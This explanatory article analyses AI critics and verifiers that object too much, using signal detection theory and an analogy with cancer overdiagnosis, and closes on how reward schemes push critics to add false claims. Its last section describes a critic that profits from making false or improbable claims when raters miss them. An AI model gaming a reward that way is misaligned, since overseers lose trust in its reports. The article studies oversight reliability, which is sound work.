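# AI critics that always find something wrong, and what false alarms cost in oversight

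## What a critic does, and the two things that determine its errors

In research on AI oversight, a critic is a model that takes a task and an answer and reports flaws in the answer. It may give written comments, a verdict (accept or reject) or a score. The critic is usually a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and the answer usually comes from another LLM or a second copy of the same one. Researchers also call such models judges, verifiers, reviewers or overseers, mostly depending on how the objections are used. Critics are useful because models write far more code and text than people can read carefully, and some of it is hard even for an expert to check.

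A critic can fail by passing flawed work or by objecting to sound work. It can avoid the first failure by objecting to everything, but then its objections don't help the reader identify which work is flawed. How often each failure happens depends on how well the critic can tell flawed work from sound work and how much evidence of a flaw it needs before it objects.

### Three jobs for a critic

The oldest of the three jobs is helping a human rater. Developers train many models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF), and raters overlook things. In an early attempt to help them, OpenAI trained models to describe flaws in summaries, and human evaluators found flaws much more often when they could see these critiques (*AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws*, 2022). *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and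 colleagues, 2024) moved from summaries to computer code. Its critic, CriticGPT, receives a question and an answer, quotes the parts of the answer that look wrong and comments on each. In one arrangement, a contractor reviewing the code started from the critic's comments and could keep, edit, delete or add to them. Contractors often deleted some. Because the person still decides in this setting, a bad objection does harm only if the person believes it or spends time on it.

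A critic can also supply the reward in training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. When a critic does the scoring, its objections turn directly into numbers that change the model, and nobody reads them individually. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in such scoring. The scorers include rules that compare a final answer with an answer key, test suites that run a program, and language models that judge a response. Only the language models are critics in the sense used here, but the same error calculations apply to all of them.

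The third job is reviewing work before release. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe OpenAI's automated code reviewer, which reads a proposed change to a code base (a "pull request") before anyone merges it. By October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 external pull requests a day. On pull requests that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had written entirely, it commented in 36% of cases, and 46% of those comments led the author to change the code. (The other 54% are not all mistakes, since an author can ignore a correct comment, and some of the 46% may have been changes that nobody needed.)

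These jobs call for different critics, and Trębacz and colleagues warn against using one for both. They want their training-time checks to catch as many potential mistakes as possible, and they accept that such checks will be over-sensitive. For the reviewer whose comments people read, they would rather miss some mistakes than raise false alarms, because developers stop using a noisy tool. So whether a critic objects too much depends on what it is for.

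### Four outcomes, and a clash of names

Suppose for now that each piece of work is either flawed or sound, and that the critic either objects to it or lets it pass. This gives four possible outcomes.

| | The work is flawed | The work is sound |
|---|---|---|
| **The critic objects** | Hit | False alarm |
| **The critic passes the work** | Miss | Correct pass |

A critic's hit rate, *H*, is the share of flawed work it objects to, and its false-alarm rate, *FA*, is the share of sound work it objects to. These two rates determine the miss rate, 1 − *H*, and the rate of correct passes, 1 − *FA*. Youden's index is *J* = *H* − *FA*. If *J* is zero, the critic objects to sound work as often as to flawed work, so its verdicts carry no information about whether the work is flawed.

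The clearest false alarm is a hallucinated flaw, an objection to a problem that does not exist. Nitpicks, which OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* defines as "small complaints that are unhelpful", are harder to classify. A nitpick is true, so it does not fit neatly in either column of the table. Medicine has the same problem with overdiagnosis, the detection of real abnormalities that would never have caused harm.

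From here on, "positive" means that the critic objects, just as a positive medical test indicates disease. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a study of LLM overseers, uses the same convention. Papers on verifiers usually use "positive" to mean that the verifier judges the answer right, and the difference causes confusion. In Gupta and Joshi's terms, a false positive rewards an incorrect response, which is a miss in the table above, and a false negative rejects a correct one, which is a false alarm.

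Their survey reports that an LLM verifier produced 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The verifier passed a third of the wrong answers and objected to about a sixth of the right ones, so its larger problem was objecting too little. A reader who took "false positive" in its medical sense would think the verifier objected to a third of all sound work.

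Youden's index, *J*, has the same value whichever way round a paper names its errors. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a paper on training with noisy verifiers, defines *J* as the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, with acceptance as the positive. Both this definition and *H* − *FA* equal one minus the miss rate minus the false-alarm rate.

### Evidence and a threshold

Signal detection theory grew out of work on radar and human perception in the early 1950s. Its standard statement is *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*, a 1966 book by David Green and John Swets. The theory solves the problem of separating a person's ability to detect a signal from their tendency to report one. For example, a listener in an experiment who reports hearing a faint tone on 93% of the trials that contain one could have sharp hearing or a habit of saying yes, and the hit rate alone isn't enough to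 tell which.

*Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) recounts a 1949 address to the Radiological Society of North America in which Garland noted that different radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. The profession found this disturbing and mysterious, and did not yet have the theory to explain it. Part of the explanation turned out to be that some radiologists needed less evidence than others before they called an image abnormal.

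In this theory, a critic sums up the evidence that a piece of work is flawed as a single number, and objects if that number exceeds a threshold. Flawed work produces more evidence on average than sound work, but both vary. An unusual but correct proof can look suspicious, and code that looks clean can contain a bug. If the two kinds of work are plotted as bell curves, with sound work on the left and flawed work on the right, the curves overlap. The hit rate is the share of the flawed curve to the right of the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the sound curve to the right of it.

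The hit rate and the false-alarm rate both rise when the threshold moves left and both fall when it moves right. Raising the hit rate while lowering the false-alarm rate requires reducing the overlap between the curves.

The theory gives each of these its own measure. Sensitivity, *d'* ("d prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in units of their standard deviation. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the point midway between the centres. The formulas are

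$$d' = z(H) - z(FA), \qquad c = -\frac{z(H) + z(FA)}{2}$$

where *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve: *z*(0.5) is 0, *z*(0.84) is about 1 and *z*(0.16) is about −1.

Both formulas follow from placing the centre of the sound curve at 0, the centre of the flawed curve at *d'* and the threshold at *t*, with both curves having a standard deviation of 1. *FA* is the share of sound work above the threshold, so *z*(*FA*) = −*t*. *H* is the share of flawed work above it, so *z*(*H*) = *d'* − *t*. Subtracting the first value from the second gives *d'*. Adding the two, halving the sum and changing its sign gives *c* = *t* − *d'*/2, which is how far the threshold lies from the midpoint between the centres. The critic objects readily when *c* is negative, is reluctant to object when *c* is positive, and leans neither way when *c* is 0.

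Stanislaw and Todorov give an example with a hit rate of 0.9332 and a false-alarm rate of 0.3085. The *z* values are 1.5 and −0.5, so *d'* is 2.0 and *c* is −0.5. A critic with these rates would catch 93% of flawed work and object to 31% of sound work. The MATH-500 verifier above has a *d'* of about 1.4 and a *c* of about +0.3, where the positive *c* reflects its reluctance to object.

Now keep the sensitivity at 2.0 and move only the threshold:

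| Criterion *c* | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Youden's *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1.0 | 50.0% | 2.3% | 0.48 |
| 0 | 84.1% | 15.9% | 0.68 |
| −0.5 | 93.3% | 30.9% | 0.62 |
| −1.0 | 97.7% | 50.0% | 0.48 |
| −2.5 | 99.98% | 93.3% | 0.07 |

Every row describes the same ability to see flaws. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve. It runs from the corner where the critic never objects to the corner where it always does. For a critic with no sensitivity, the curve is a straight diagonal between those corners, and it bows further from the diagonal as sensitivity increases. The area under the curve summarises sensitivity across all thresholds, and ranges from 0.5 for a useless critic to 1 for a perfect one. It equals the chance that the critic, given one flawed and one sound piece of work, would pick out the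 flawed one. With a *d'* of 2.0, the area is about 0.92.

To plot the curve for a real critic, an evaluator needs graded answers instead of yes-or-no verdicts. If the critic rates how likely each item is to be flawed on a scale from 1 to 6, the evaluator can set the threshold between any two neighbouring ratings, which gives five points on the curve.

The signs need the same care as the names. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, count acceptance as the "yes", so their *c* has the opposite sign: a low value marks a judge that accepts readily. Their *d'* agrees with the one here. (They also use "correct rejection" for the rejection of a wrong answer, which is a hit in the table above. In psychology the same phrase means correctly saying that no signal was there.)

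### Two critics that object to nearly everything

The bottom row of the last table describes a critic with good sensitivity and an extreme criterion. It objects to 93.3% of sound work. A second critic with no sensitivity, a *d'* of 0, and a criterion of −1.5 would object to 93.3% of both sound and flawed work. On a test with 50 flawed items, the first would probably miss none and the second three or four. Someone reading their objections would find it hard to tell the two critics apart.

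With both thresholds at the midpoint, the first critic catches 84% of flawed work and objects to 16% of sound work. The second objects to half of each, which is no better than flipping a coin.

The two critics need different remedies. The first needs a higher threshold, which might take only a change of instructions or a stricter cut-off on a score. A higher threshold would make the second critic raise fewer false alarms but miss more real flaws. It needs to detect flaws better, through a more capable model or more information about the work. OpenAI's code reviewer is an example of both kinds of change. Trębacz and colleagues could trade real bugs caught against spurious comments by changing the reviewer's guidelines, which moves it along one curve. When they gave a GPT-5 reviewer access to the whole code repository and let it run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false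 alarms, which no threshold change can achieve.

An older example comes from industry, where quality-control inspectors often detect fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. Stanislaw and Todorov report that the usual cause is a change in response bias, and that recognizing this helped managers find remedies that would have failed if the inspectors had been losing their ability to see faults.

*J* is 0.07 for the first critic and 0 for the second, so it does not separate them, even though one of them could be very useful. It measures how much information the verdicts carry at the current threshold, not how much they could carry at a better one. If a critic objects to every item in a test, both of its rates are 1 and the formula for *d'* gives no value. Most researchers then set *d'* to zero by convention. That can be quite wrong for an over-objecting critic, and only graded scores can show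 whether it is.

An experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests that this separation also holds for language models. They gave five LLM overseers 19 tasks in which an assistant recommended a restaurant, either correctly or with one planted error, and varied how detailed an account of its own checking the assistant attached. The overseers' pooled accuracy fell from 0.80 with no account to 0.70 with the most detailed one. Over the same range, *c* moved from −0.94 to −1.58 and false alarms rose from 39% to 60%, but *d'* did not fall (it went from 2.42 to 2.68). Chen and colleagues draw the same conclusion about remedies, that poor sensitivity calls for a more capable model and a misplaced criterion calls for recalibration. The *d'* values are less certain than the finding that false alarms rose while hits did not fall, because the hit rates were between 99% and 100%, where *d'* depends heavily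 on the statistical correction used for extreme rates. The planted errors were always visible in the evidence, so the experiment does not show how sensitive the overseers are to well-hidden flaws.

Models with equal accuracy can also behave in opposite ways. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) study a different decision, whether a model should act (for example by calling an external tool) or hold back. On one benchmark, two small models have almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 for gemma-2-9b and 0.64 for Phi-3.5-mini. Yet gemma-2-9b seldom uses the tool, even when it is needed, while Phi-3.5-mini uses it most of the time, often unnecessarily. To move the criterion directly, Dong and colleagues adjusted a model's internal activations, then trained the model to imitate its own adjusted copy. The criterion shifted in four models without a significant change in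 sensitivity, which is decent evidence that the distinction between the two is real.

Some controls change more than the criterion. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested temperature, the setting that governs how random a model's output is. Across 168,000 trials of factual question answering, raising the temperature changed both the criterion and the area under the ROC curve.

### Why a better worker makes a worse-looking critic

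The hit rate and the false-alarm rate each describe one column of the table of outcomes. People who receive a critic's objections want to know its precision, the share of objections that are right, which describes the top row. Precision depends on both rates and on the base rate, the share of the checked work that is flawed.

Suppose a critic with a 90% hit rate and a 30% false-alarm rate (a *d'* of about 1.8 and a *c* of about −0.4) reviews 1,000 pieces of work.

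| Share of work flawed | Hits | False alarms | All objections | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 150 | 600 | 75% |
| 10% | 90 | 270 | 360 | 25% |
| 1% | 9 | 297 | 306 | 3% |

If 10% of 1,000 items are flawed, a critic that catches 90% of flawed items and objects to 30% of sound ones will raise 90 correct objections and 270 false alarms, so one objection in four is right. If only 1% are flawed, 9 of its 306 objections are right, or about one in 34. The critic's error rates are the same in both cases, but its objections are less reliable when fewer items are flawed.

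Odds make the pattern easier to see. This critic's hit rate is three times its false-alarm rate, so an objection triples the odds that the work is flawed. That raises the odds from 1:9 to 1:3 at a base rate of 10%, but only from 1:99 to 1:33 at a base rate of 1%.

Raising the threshold makes a larger share of the critic's objections correct, but it also makes the critic miss more flaws. To get back to one correct objection in four at a base rate of 1%, with the same sensitivity, this critic would have to cut its false-alarm rate to below 1%, and its hit rate would fall from 90% to about 28%. Overall accuracy is a misleading measure too, because a critic that never objects would judge 99% of this work correctly, while the critic in the example judges about 70% of it correctly.

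The example holds both rates fixed while the work improves, but real critics' rates change. *Variation in Verification* (2025) pairs 15 verifier models with 15 models that generate answers. As the generators get stronger, the verifiers accept correct answers more often, which means fewer false alarms. But they also catch errors less often, because strong generators make fewer surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, than weak ones do. The decline can be steep. In one result that Gupta and Joshi report, a verifier working without a reference answer caught 68% of wrong answers at first but only 17% as the generator improved.

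These two changes have opposite effects on precision. With a hit rate of 17% and a base rate of 1%, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.5% for a quarter of the objections to be right. Some critics may achieve that on easy material. But people most want help with hard problems, and the same survey describes a verifier that rejected 49% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. The base-rate effect is therefore a good default expectation, though the exact figures in the table are only illustrative.

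### Where the theory fits critics badly

The formulas for *d'* and *c* assume that the two bell curves are equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov call this assumption particularly suspect for some tasks, and the one full fit to language models supports their doubt. When the widths are equal, an ROC curve plotted with *z* values on both axes should be a line with a slope of 1. Cacioli found slopes below 1 in all 42 conditions tested, some as low as 0.52. Those models were answering questions, and the "signal" was a correct answer, so the slopes do not apply directly to critics. Still, evidence about flawed work probably varies more than evidence about sound work, because flaws range from immediate crashes to a subtle error in one rarely used branch.

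This matters most for critics that over-object. Suppose the centres of the curves are 2 units apart and the flawed curve is 1.67 times as wide as the sound one (a slope of 0.6). With the threshold one unit above the sound centre, the critic catches 73% of flawed work, objects to 16% of sound work and has a measured *d'* of 1.6. Lowering the threshold by two units raises those rates to 96% and 84% and halves the measured *d'* to 0.8. An evaluator might well reject the critic as incapable, although only its threshold has changed. The area under a full ROC curve does not depend on the threshold.

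Dong and colleagues emphasise a related problem with comparing *c* between tests, which is that *c* is measured relative to each benchmark's own mix of examples. Suppose a critic keeps its threshold half a unit above the centre of the sound curve on two tests. Its *c* is −0.5 on a test with blatant flaws and a *d'* of 2, which makes it look too ready to object, but 0 on a test with subtler flaws and a *d'* of 1, which makes it look neutral.

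The theory also assumes one judgement per item, whereas a written critique usually makes several claims. At its standard setting, CriticGPT commented on four passages per answer on average. A critique can identify a serious bug in one comment and invent another in the next, so it is both a hit and a false alarm and needs separate scoring methods. A critic can also score a hit by accident, by objecting to flawed work for a reason unrelated to the flaw. Chen and colleagues found that in 98% of their overseers' hits, the overseer named the requirement that the recommendation actually violated. Longer work gives a critic more chances to raise a false alarm. If a critic has a 5% chance of raising a false objection at each of 20 independent points in a sound piece of work, the chance of at least one is 64%. McAleese and colleagues found a similar pattern with the length of the critique. Longer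 critiques covered more of the real problems but were also more likely to contain hallucinated bugs and nitpicks.

Finally, the table of outcomes requires someone to decide which outputs are flawed and which are sound. That decision can depend on what the designer cares about. Gupta and Joshi point out that a correct answer reached through faulty steps counts as flawed if the designer cares about the reasoning and as sound if only the answer matters. The labels can also be wrong. McAleese and colleagues ran their critics on ChatGPT training data that human raters had marked "flawless" and confirmed hundreds of errors in it. Each of those finds would have counted as a false alarm if scored against the original labels.

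Such label errors can greatly inflate the measured false-alarm rate of a good critic but barely change that of a bad one. If 5% of the items labeled sound in a test actually contain a flaw, and a critic catches 90% of flaws, a true false-alarm rate of 30% will be measured as 33%, while a true rate of 2% will be measured as about 6.4%. In the second case, about 70% of the apparent false alarms will be correct objections.

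## What medical screening shows about finding harmless abnormalities

Cancer screening had a version of the nitpick problem long before AI critics existed. Screening means testing people who have no symptoms, and some of the abnormalities it finds are real but harmless. Medical researchers have tried to measure how often this happens and to reduce it, with mixed success at both.

### False positives, overdiagnosis and wider definitions

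*Overdiagnosis in Cancer* (Welch and Black, 2010) defines overdiagnosis as the diagnosis of a condition that would otherwise never have caused symptoms or death. An overdiagnosed person has the disease, whereas a false positive is a positive test in someone who does not. A more careful look usually exposes a false positive, but it would only confirm an overdiagnosed cancer, because the tumour meets the pathologist's criteria for cancer.

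A cancer can be harmless because it stops growing or regresses, or because it grows so slowly that the patient dies of something else first. Even a fast-growing cancer can be an overdiagnosis if doctors find it when it is tiny, or in someone with little time left to live.

Doctors can also create patients by widening the definition of a disease. Brodersen, Kramer and colleagues (2018), in *Focusing on overdiagnosis as a driver of too much medicine*, distinguish this from detecting harmless abnormalities. A wider definition counts more people as ill, although their bodies have not changed. Wider criteria for gestational diabetes, for example, doubled its prevalence without improving the health of mothers or newborns. The Lown Institute's *What exactly do we mean by overdiagnosis?* describes both as forms of overdiagnosis, calling the detection of harmless abnormalities "maldetection" and the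 widening of definitions "misclassification". The distinction matters here because a better test does not correct a definition that is too wide.

### How researchers infer overdiagnosis

Doctors cannot tell at the time of diagnosis which patients they are overdiagnosing, so they tend to treat everyone. Once a patient is treated, no one can observe whether the abnormality would have caused harm if left alone. Welch and Black explain that overdiagnosis is certain only if the patient goes untreated and then dies of another cause. Researchers therefore study it in groups rather than in individual patients.

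Autopsies show how much disease goes undetected. In a 1985 study described by Welch and Black, Harach and colleagues sliced the thyroid glands of 101 dead Finnish adults at 2.5 mm intervals and found papillary carcinoma, the most common thyroid cancer, in 36% of them. Many of the tumours were smaller than the gap between slices, and the team estimated that thin enough slices would reveal cancer in nearly everyone. Yet the lifetime risk of dying of thyroid cancer, or of having it spread to distant organs, is about 0.1%. The apparent rate of thyroid cancer in a population therefore depends heavily on how hard doctors look.

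The strongest evidence that screening finds harmless cancers comes from randomised trials with long follow-up. Screening finds cancers earlier, so the screened group should have more diagnoses at first even if none are needless. After the trial ends, the control group should catch up as its undetected cancers begin to cause symptoms. If a gap remains many years later, the extra cancers in the screened group would probably never have caused symptoms.

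In a trial of mammography (X-ray screening for breast cancer) in Malmö, Sweden, doctors had found 741 breast cancers in the screened group after ten years and 591 in the control group. Over the next 15 years, the gap narrowed from 150 to 115. Screening had found about 477 of the cancers, so roughly 24% of those were overdiagnoses. A trial of lung cancer screening at the Mayo Clinic ended with 143 cancers in the screened group and 87 in the control group. The gap narrowed by ten within five years and did not narrow in the following 16, which left an excess of 46 cancers, or 51% of the 90 that screening had found. That result is surprising because lung cancer has a reputation as one of the most rapidly fatal diseases.

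Without a trial, researchers compare diagnoses with deaths. If diagnoses climb steeply and deaths stay flat, doctors are probably finding more harmless disease. Dangerous cancers could instead have become more common while treatment improved by just enough to keep deaths flat, but that would be a coincidence. Carter (2017) cautions in *Overdiagnosis* that incidence alone cannot establish overdiagnosis, because one also needs to know what benefits and harms the diagnoses produced. Some screening produces both. In a large European trial of a blood test for prostate cancer, deaths from the disease fell by 20% while diagnoses rose by 70%, and Welch and Black estimate that about 60% of the cancers the test detected were overdiagnoses.

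### Thyroid cancer in South Korea

South Korea began a national cancer screening programme in 1999. It did not cover the thyroid, but clinics already owned ultrasound machines and offered a neck scan as an extra for $30 to $50. The ASCO Post's *South Korean Study Sparks Warnings About the Hazards of Overscreening* reports that Ahn, Kim and Welch found in 2014 that the rate of thyroid cancer diagnosis had risen 15-fold since 1993, while the death rate had not changed. Tumours under 20 mm across accounted for 94% of the increase between 1999 and 2008, according to Medical Xpress' *Screening to blame for thyroid cancer 'epidemic' in South Korea* (2016).

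Almost all of these patients were treated. About two-thirds had radical surgery and now need replacement hormones for life. Among more than 15,000 people who had surgery, 11% developed hypoparathyroidism, a hormone deficiency that lowers blood calcium, and 2% had a paralysed vocal cord.

A group of Korean doctors then appealed to the public, in print and on television, not to have the scans. MDedge reports that surgeons performed 35% fewer thyroid operations the following year. The appeal probably wasn't the only cause. *Decreasing trends in thyroid cancer incidence in South Korea* (Oh, Lim and colleagues, 2021) shows that incidence rose from 6.3 per 100,000 people in 1999 to 63.4 in 2012 and was already falling before the public debate began in 2014. The paper suggests that revised guidelines on examining thyroid nodules started the decline and that the debate sped it up.

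It is harder to tell whether the decline in screening led to more deaths. In *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) report that patients diagnosed with thyroid cancer in 2013 died of it at a rate of 0.76 per 1,000 person-years, compared with 2.70 for those diagnosed in 2018.

Part of this rise is expected, because removing harmless cases from a group of patients raises the group's death rate even if nobody extra dies. Diagnoses fell by about 45% between 2012 and 2015 and then held steady, which would raise the rate by a factor of at most 1.8, but it rose by a factor of about 3.6. Some of the remainder may come from short follow-up, since Kim and colleagues could track the 2018 patients for two years at most, and people who are gravely ill at diagnosis tend to die early. Some may also be a real increase.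 Kim and colleagues raise the possibility that doctors now overlook high-risk patients, but they lacked data on tumour type and stage and could not settle the question.

Deaths in the whole population are a better guide, because harmless diagnoses do not dilute them. Park, Jung and colleagues find in *Cancer Statistics in Korea* that the thyroid cancer death rate has fallen since 2003, both during the surge in diagnoses and after it, so calling it "flat" was a simplification. The fall began early in the surge and continued for a decade after the peak, which weakens the case for crediting the scans. Because this cancer is so slow, any harm from screening less could still take longer to appear.

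The change in practice did not last. Incidence has been rising again since 2016, and thyroid cancer has been Korea's most common cancer since 2019. The Financial News' *Korean men are getting this cancer the most* (2026) gives a five-year relative survival rate of 100.2% for Korean thyroid cancer, which means that people with the diagnosis are about as likely to be alive after five years as people in the general population.

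### Why estimates for mammography disagree

Breast cancer screening is a harder case, because it does seem to prevent some deaths. Estimates of how much overdiagnosis it causes vary widely. *Is there excess mortality in women screened with mammography* collects four of the estimates below, from Denmark, Italy, Australia and France. *Mammography*, a set of European recommendations on what to tell women, gives a low figure, while *Overdetection of Breast Cancer* cites an American estimate by Ryser and colleagues. The highest American figure comes from a 2012 analysis by Bleyer and Welch. Other cancer experts immediately challenged it, according to Science-Based Medicine's *A holiday round in the mammography debate*.

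| Evidence | Estimated overdiagnosis |
|---|---|
| Danish study of 57,763 screened women | 2.3% |
| European recommendations | 6.5% (range 1–10%) |
| Study of 61,568 women in Florence | 13% |
| Ryser and colleagues' model, from 36,000 American women | 15% |
| Malmö trial, cancers found by screening | 24% |
| Bleyer and Welch, American population trends | nearly a third |
| Australian model | nearly half |
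| French comparison of age cohorts, ages 50–64 | 76% |

Part of the disagreement is about what to count. The 115 excess cancers in Malmö are 24% of the cancers that screening found but 16% of all the cancers in the screened group. If the researchers had stopped counting when the trial ended, they would have had 150 excess cancers, or 31% of those found by screening, because some cancers that screening finds early had not yet been diagnosed in the control group. Studies without a randomised control group also have to estimate how much breast cancer there would have been without screening, and that estimate depends on adjustments for factors such as obesity, alcohol and hormone therapy.

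The figures in the middle of the table are probably the most credible. The Malmö trial compared randomly assigned groups, and Ryser and colleagues modelled both kinds of harmless cancer directly. About a third of their overdiagnosed cases were tumours that would not progress, and the rest were in patients who would have died of another cause before the tumour harmed them.

The ratio of deaths prevented to women overdiagnosed is even less certain than the percentages. The European recommendations cite a calculation that screening 1,000 women from age 50 to 69 prevents seven to nine deaths and overdiagnoses four women, or about two deaths prevented for each overdiagnosis. Welch and Black calculate one death prevented for every two women overdiagnosed in Malmö, and cite others who estimate one for every ten. The highest and lowest ratios differ by a factor of 20, despite decades of research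 on one of the most studied tests in medicine.

### Why overdiagnosis sustains itself

When an overdiagnosed patient has surgery and survives, she, her friends and her doctor reasonably conclude that the test saved her life. Welch and Black call this the popularity paradox of screening, in which the more overdiagnosis a test causes, the more people believe it saved their lives.

Survival statistics reinforce the belief. Suppose 100 people have a cancer that kills half of them within five years. If screening then finds harmless tumours in another 100 people, five-year survival rises from 50% to 75%, even though the same 50 people die.

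Doctors are also more likely to be blamed for missing a cancer than for a needless operation, because a patient whose cancer was missed eventually falls ill and has a grievance, whereas nobody can identify which patients had a needless operation. Bulliard and Chiolero (2015), in *Screening and overdiagnosis*, list fear of missing a diagnosis and fear of litigation among the causes of overdiagnosis, along with financial incentives and patients' wish for reassurance. Research has a similar bias, according to *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error*, because it has mostly treated diagnostic error as underdiagnosis.

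### What doctors have tried

The simplest remedy is a higher threshold for calling something abnormal. Welch and Black propose ignoring small abnormalities, and often waiting to see whether they grow. One study they cite measured 53 kidney tumours on repeated scans before surgery. Twenty-one took more than two years to double in volume and seven shrank, so growth helps to separate dangerous tumours from harmless ones. Lung screening programmes already require evidence of growth before a biopsy of a small lesion. The American College of Radiology recommends no further evaluation of thyroid nodules that doctors find by accident if they are under 1.5 cm, or under 1 cm in patients younger than 35.

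The closest thing to a large test of looking less for thyroid cancer happened in Korea, where it quickly reduced diagnoses. *Overdiagnosis of Papillary Thyroid Cancer* (Francis, Davies and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in a simulation of American patients. It estimates that 67% fewer ultrasound referrals for nodules that nobody can feel would have cut incidence in 2019 by 41%, with a negligible change in overall mortality. It also estimates that 72% to 94% of American papillary thyroid cancers diagnosed between 1991 and 2019 were overdiagnoses. The paper counts a cancer as overdiagnosed if the patient would not have died of it, so the range includes some cancers that would have made patients ill.

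Active surveillance means monitoring a tumour while leaving it in place. In Japan, mass screening of infants had multiplied diagnoses of neuroblastoma, a rare childhood cancer. Doctors there offered parents active surveillance for small tumours that were doing no obvious damage. Of 17 couples, 11 accepted, and all 11 tumours regressed.

Adults have been less willing to wait. The ASCO Post notes that few patients joined a surveillance programme for small thyroid tumours at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York cancer hospital. Surveillance also causes anxiety and often ends in treatment anyway, according to *Do health professionals know about overdiagnosis in screening*. It seems easier to avoid reporting a harmless finding than to persuade someone to ignore it.

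### From tumours to objections

The three medical errors match three kinds of spurious objection fairly well. Suppose a user asks for code to sort 300 customers by surname, and the code works.

| Medical error | Critic's error | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive | Hallucinated flaw | The critic reports that the code drops the last customer, which it does not | Running the code |
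| Overdiagnosis | Nitpick | The critic notes, correctly, that the code would be slow for a million customers | Knowing how people will use the code |
| Widened definition | Invented requirement | The critic objects that the code does not remove duplicates, which nobody asked for | Reading the request |

The main lesson is that a more perceptive critic solves only part of the problem. It should hallucinate fewer flaws, but it may well report more nitpicks, because almost any long piece of work contains small imperfections. Similarly, examining thyroids in thinner slices reveals more cancer. To leave out the nitpicks, a critic also has to judge each flaw's consequences. These depend on how the work will be used, just as the importance of a diagnosis depends on the patient's future. A serious bug in a script that its author will run once and delete can matter less than a small one in a payment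 system.

The popularity paradox also applies to AI critics. A developer who acts on a nitpick sees a flaw found and fixed, and a team that counts how many comments lead to changes will record a success. If developers behave like thyroid patients, labelling a comment "minor" won't always stop them from acting on it.

The comparison is weaker on harm, because removing a thyroid is permanent, whereas a developer can undo a change in seconds. Many fixes also take less time than arguing about whether they are necessary. Acting on a nitpick is therefore often reasonable, unlike removing a harmless tumour. But someone still has to read and check the objection, and a needless change can introduce a new bug.

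A software developer can also run a program with and without a fix on the same inputs, whereas a doctor cannot both treat a patient and leave the same patient untreated. This comparison quickly exposes hallucinated flaws. It works less well for nitpicks, because the inputs that would make a small flaw matter may not arrive for years. For nitpicks, a team could borrow the design of the Malmö trial by acting on the critic's minor comments in a random half of projects and counting serious failures in both halves over a long period. If the critic's comments multiplied while failures stayed the same, most of the additional comments would probably be nitpicks.

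Small flaws can also add up, unlike small tumours in different patients. One inconsistent variable name is harmless, but 200 of them make a program hard to maintain. A trivial oddity also sometimes leads a reviewer to a serious fault. Cervical and colorectal screening offer a partial parallel, because doctors find and remove abnormal tissue before it becomes cancer. Welch and Black report falling diagnoses of both cancers and little sign of overdiagnosis, except perhaps of the precancerous tissue. A critic's minor objections are therefore useful when they concern flaws that tend to grow or spread.

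The medical comparison fits invented requirements least well. A medical definition usually changes in public and applies to everyone, so people can contest it. An AI critic can apply a new standard to one answer without announcing it, then a different standard to the next. However, users also leave many real requirements unstated. Hardly anyone who asks for a login page specifies that it should not store passwords in plain text, but a critic is right to object if it does.

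## How training teaches a critic to object too much

If training rewards a critic heavily for finding a real flaw but penalizes it only slightly for reporting a false one, the critic will learn to report more of both. Doctors face a similar imbalance, since they have more reason to fear missing a cancer than operating needlessly.

### The price of a false claim

Suppose a true claim in a critique adds *g* to the critic's reward and a false claim subtracts *l*. Adding a claim that has probability *p* of being true changes the expected reward by *pg* − (1 − *p*)*l*. This is positive when

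$$p > \frac{l}{g + l}$$

so a critic that maximises its reward will include every claim above this probability and leave out the rest. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trace the same comparison to Chow's rule, a 1970 result about when to answer a question and when to abstain.

Suppose a critic reads a program and suspects five flaws, with a 90%, 60%, 30%, 10% and 5% chance of being real. The critic earns 1 point for each true claim.

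| Loss for a false claim | Threshold | Claims reported | Expected true claims | Expected false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 50% | 2 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 20% | 3 | 1.80 | 1.20 |
| 0.04 | 4% | 5 | 1.95 | 3.05 |

The critic's ability to detect flaws is the same in every row. Cutting the loss from 1 to 0.04 adds about 0.5 true claims and 2.5 false ones.

Raters make mistakes, so a critic isn't penalised for every false claim. Suppose it gains *g* for each claim raters credit and loses *l* for each claim they reject. If raters credit every true claim but catch only a share *q* of the false ones, the average loss from a false claim is *ql* − (1 − *q*)*g*. When *g* and *l* are both 1 and raters catch half of the false claims, this loss is zero, so the critic gains on average from any claim that might be true, however improbable. If raters catch fewer than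 half, it gains on average even from claims that are certainly false. Telling raters to punish false claims severely therefore helps only if they can recognise them.

A real critic does not calculate any of this, so the formula is much better for predicting which way a reward pushes the critic than where the critic ends up.

### A critic that had to find something

OpenAI's early critics of summaries learned by imitation, so no reward pushed them to add claims. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to write critiques like those they had collected from people. They "forced" the model to write a critique even if the summary was perfect. A separate "critiqueability" score estimated the probability that the summary had a flaw, and could be used to decide whether to ask for a critique. Without a threshold on that score, the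 critic would have objected to every summary.

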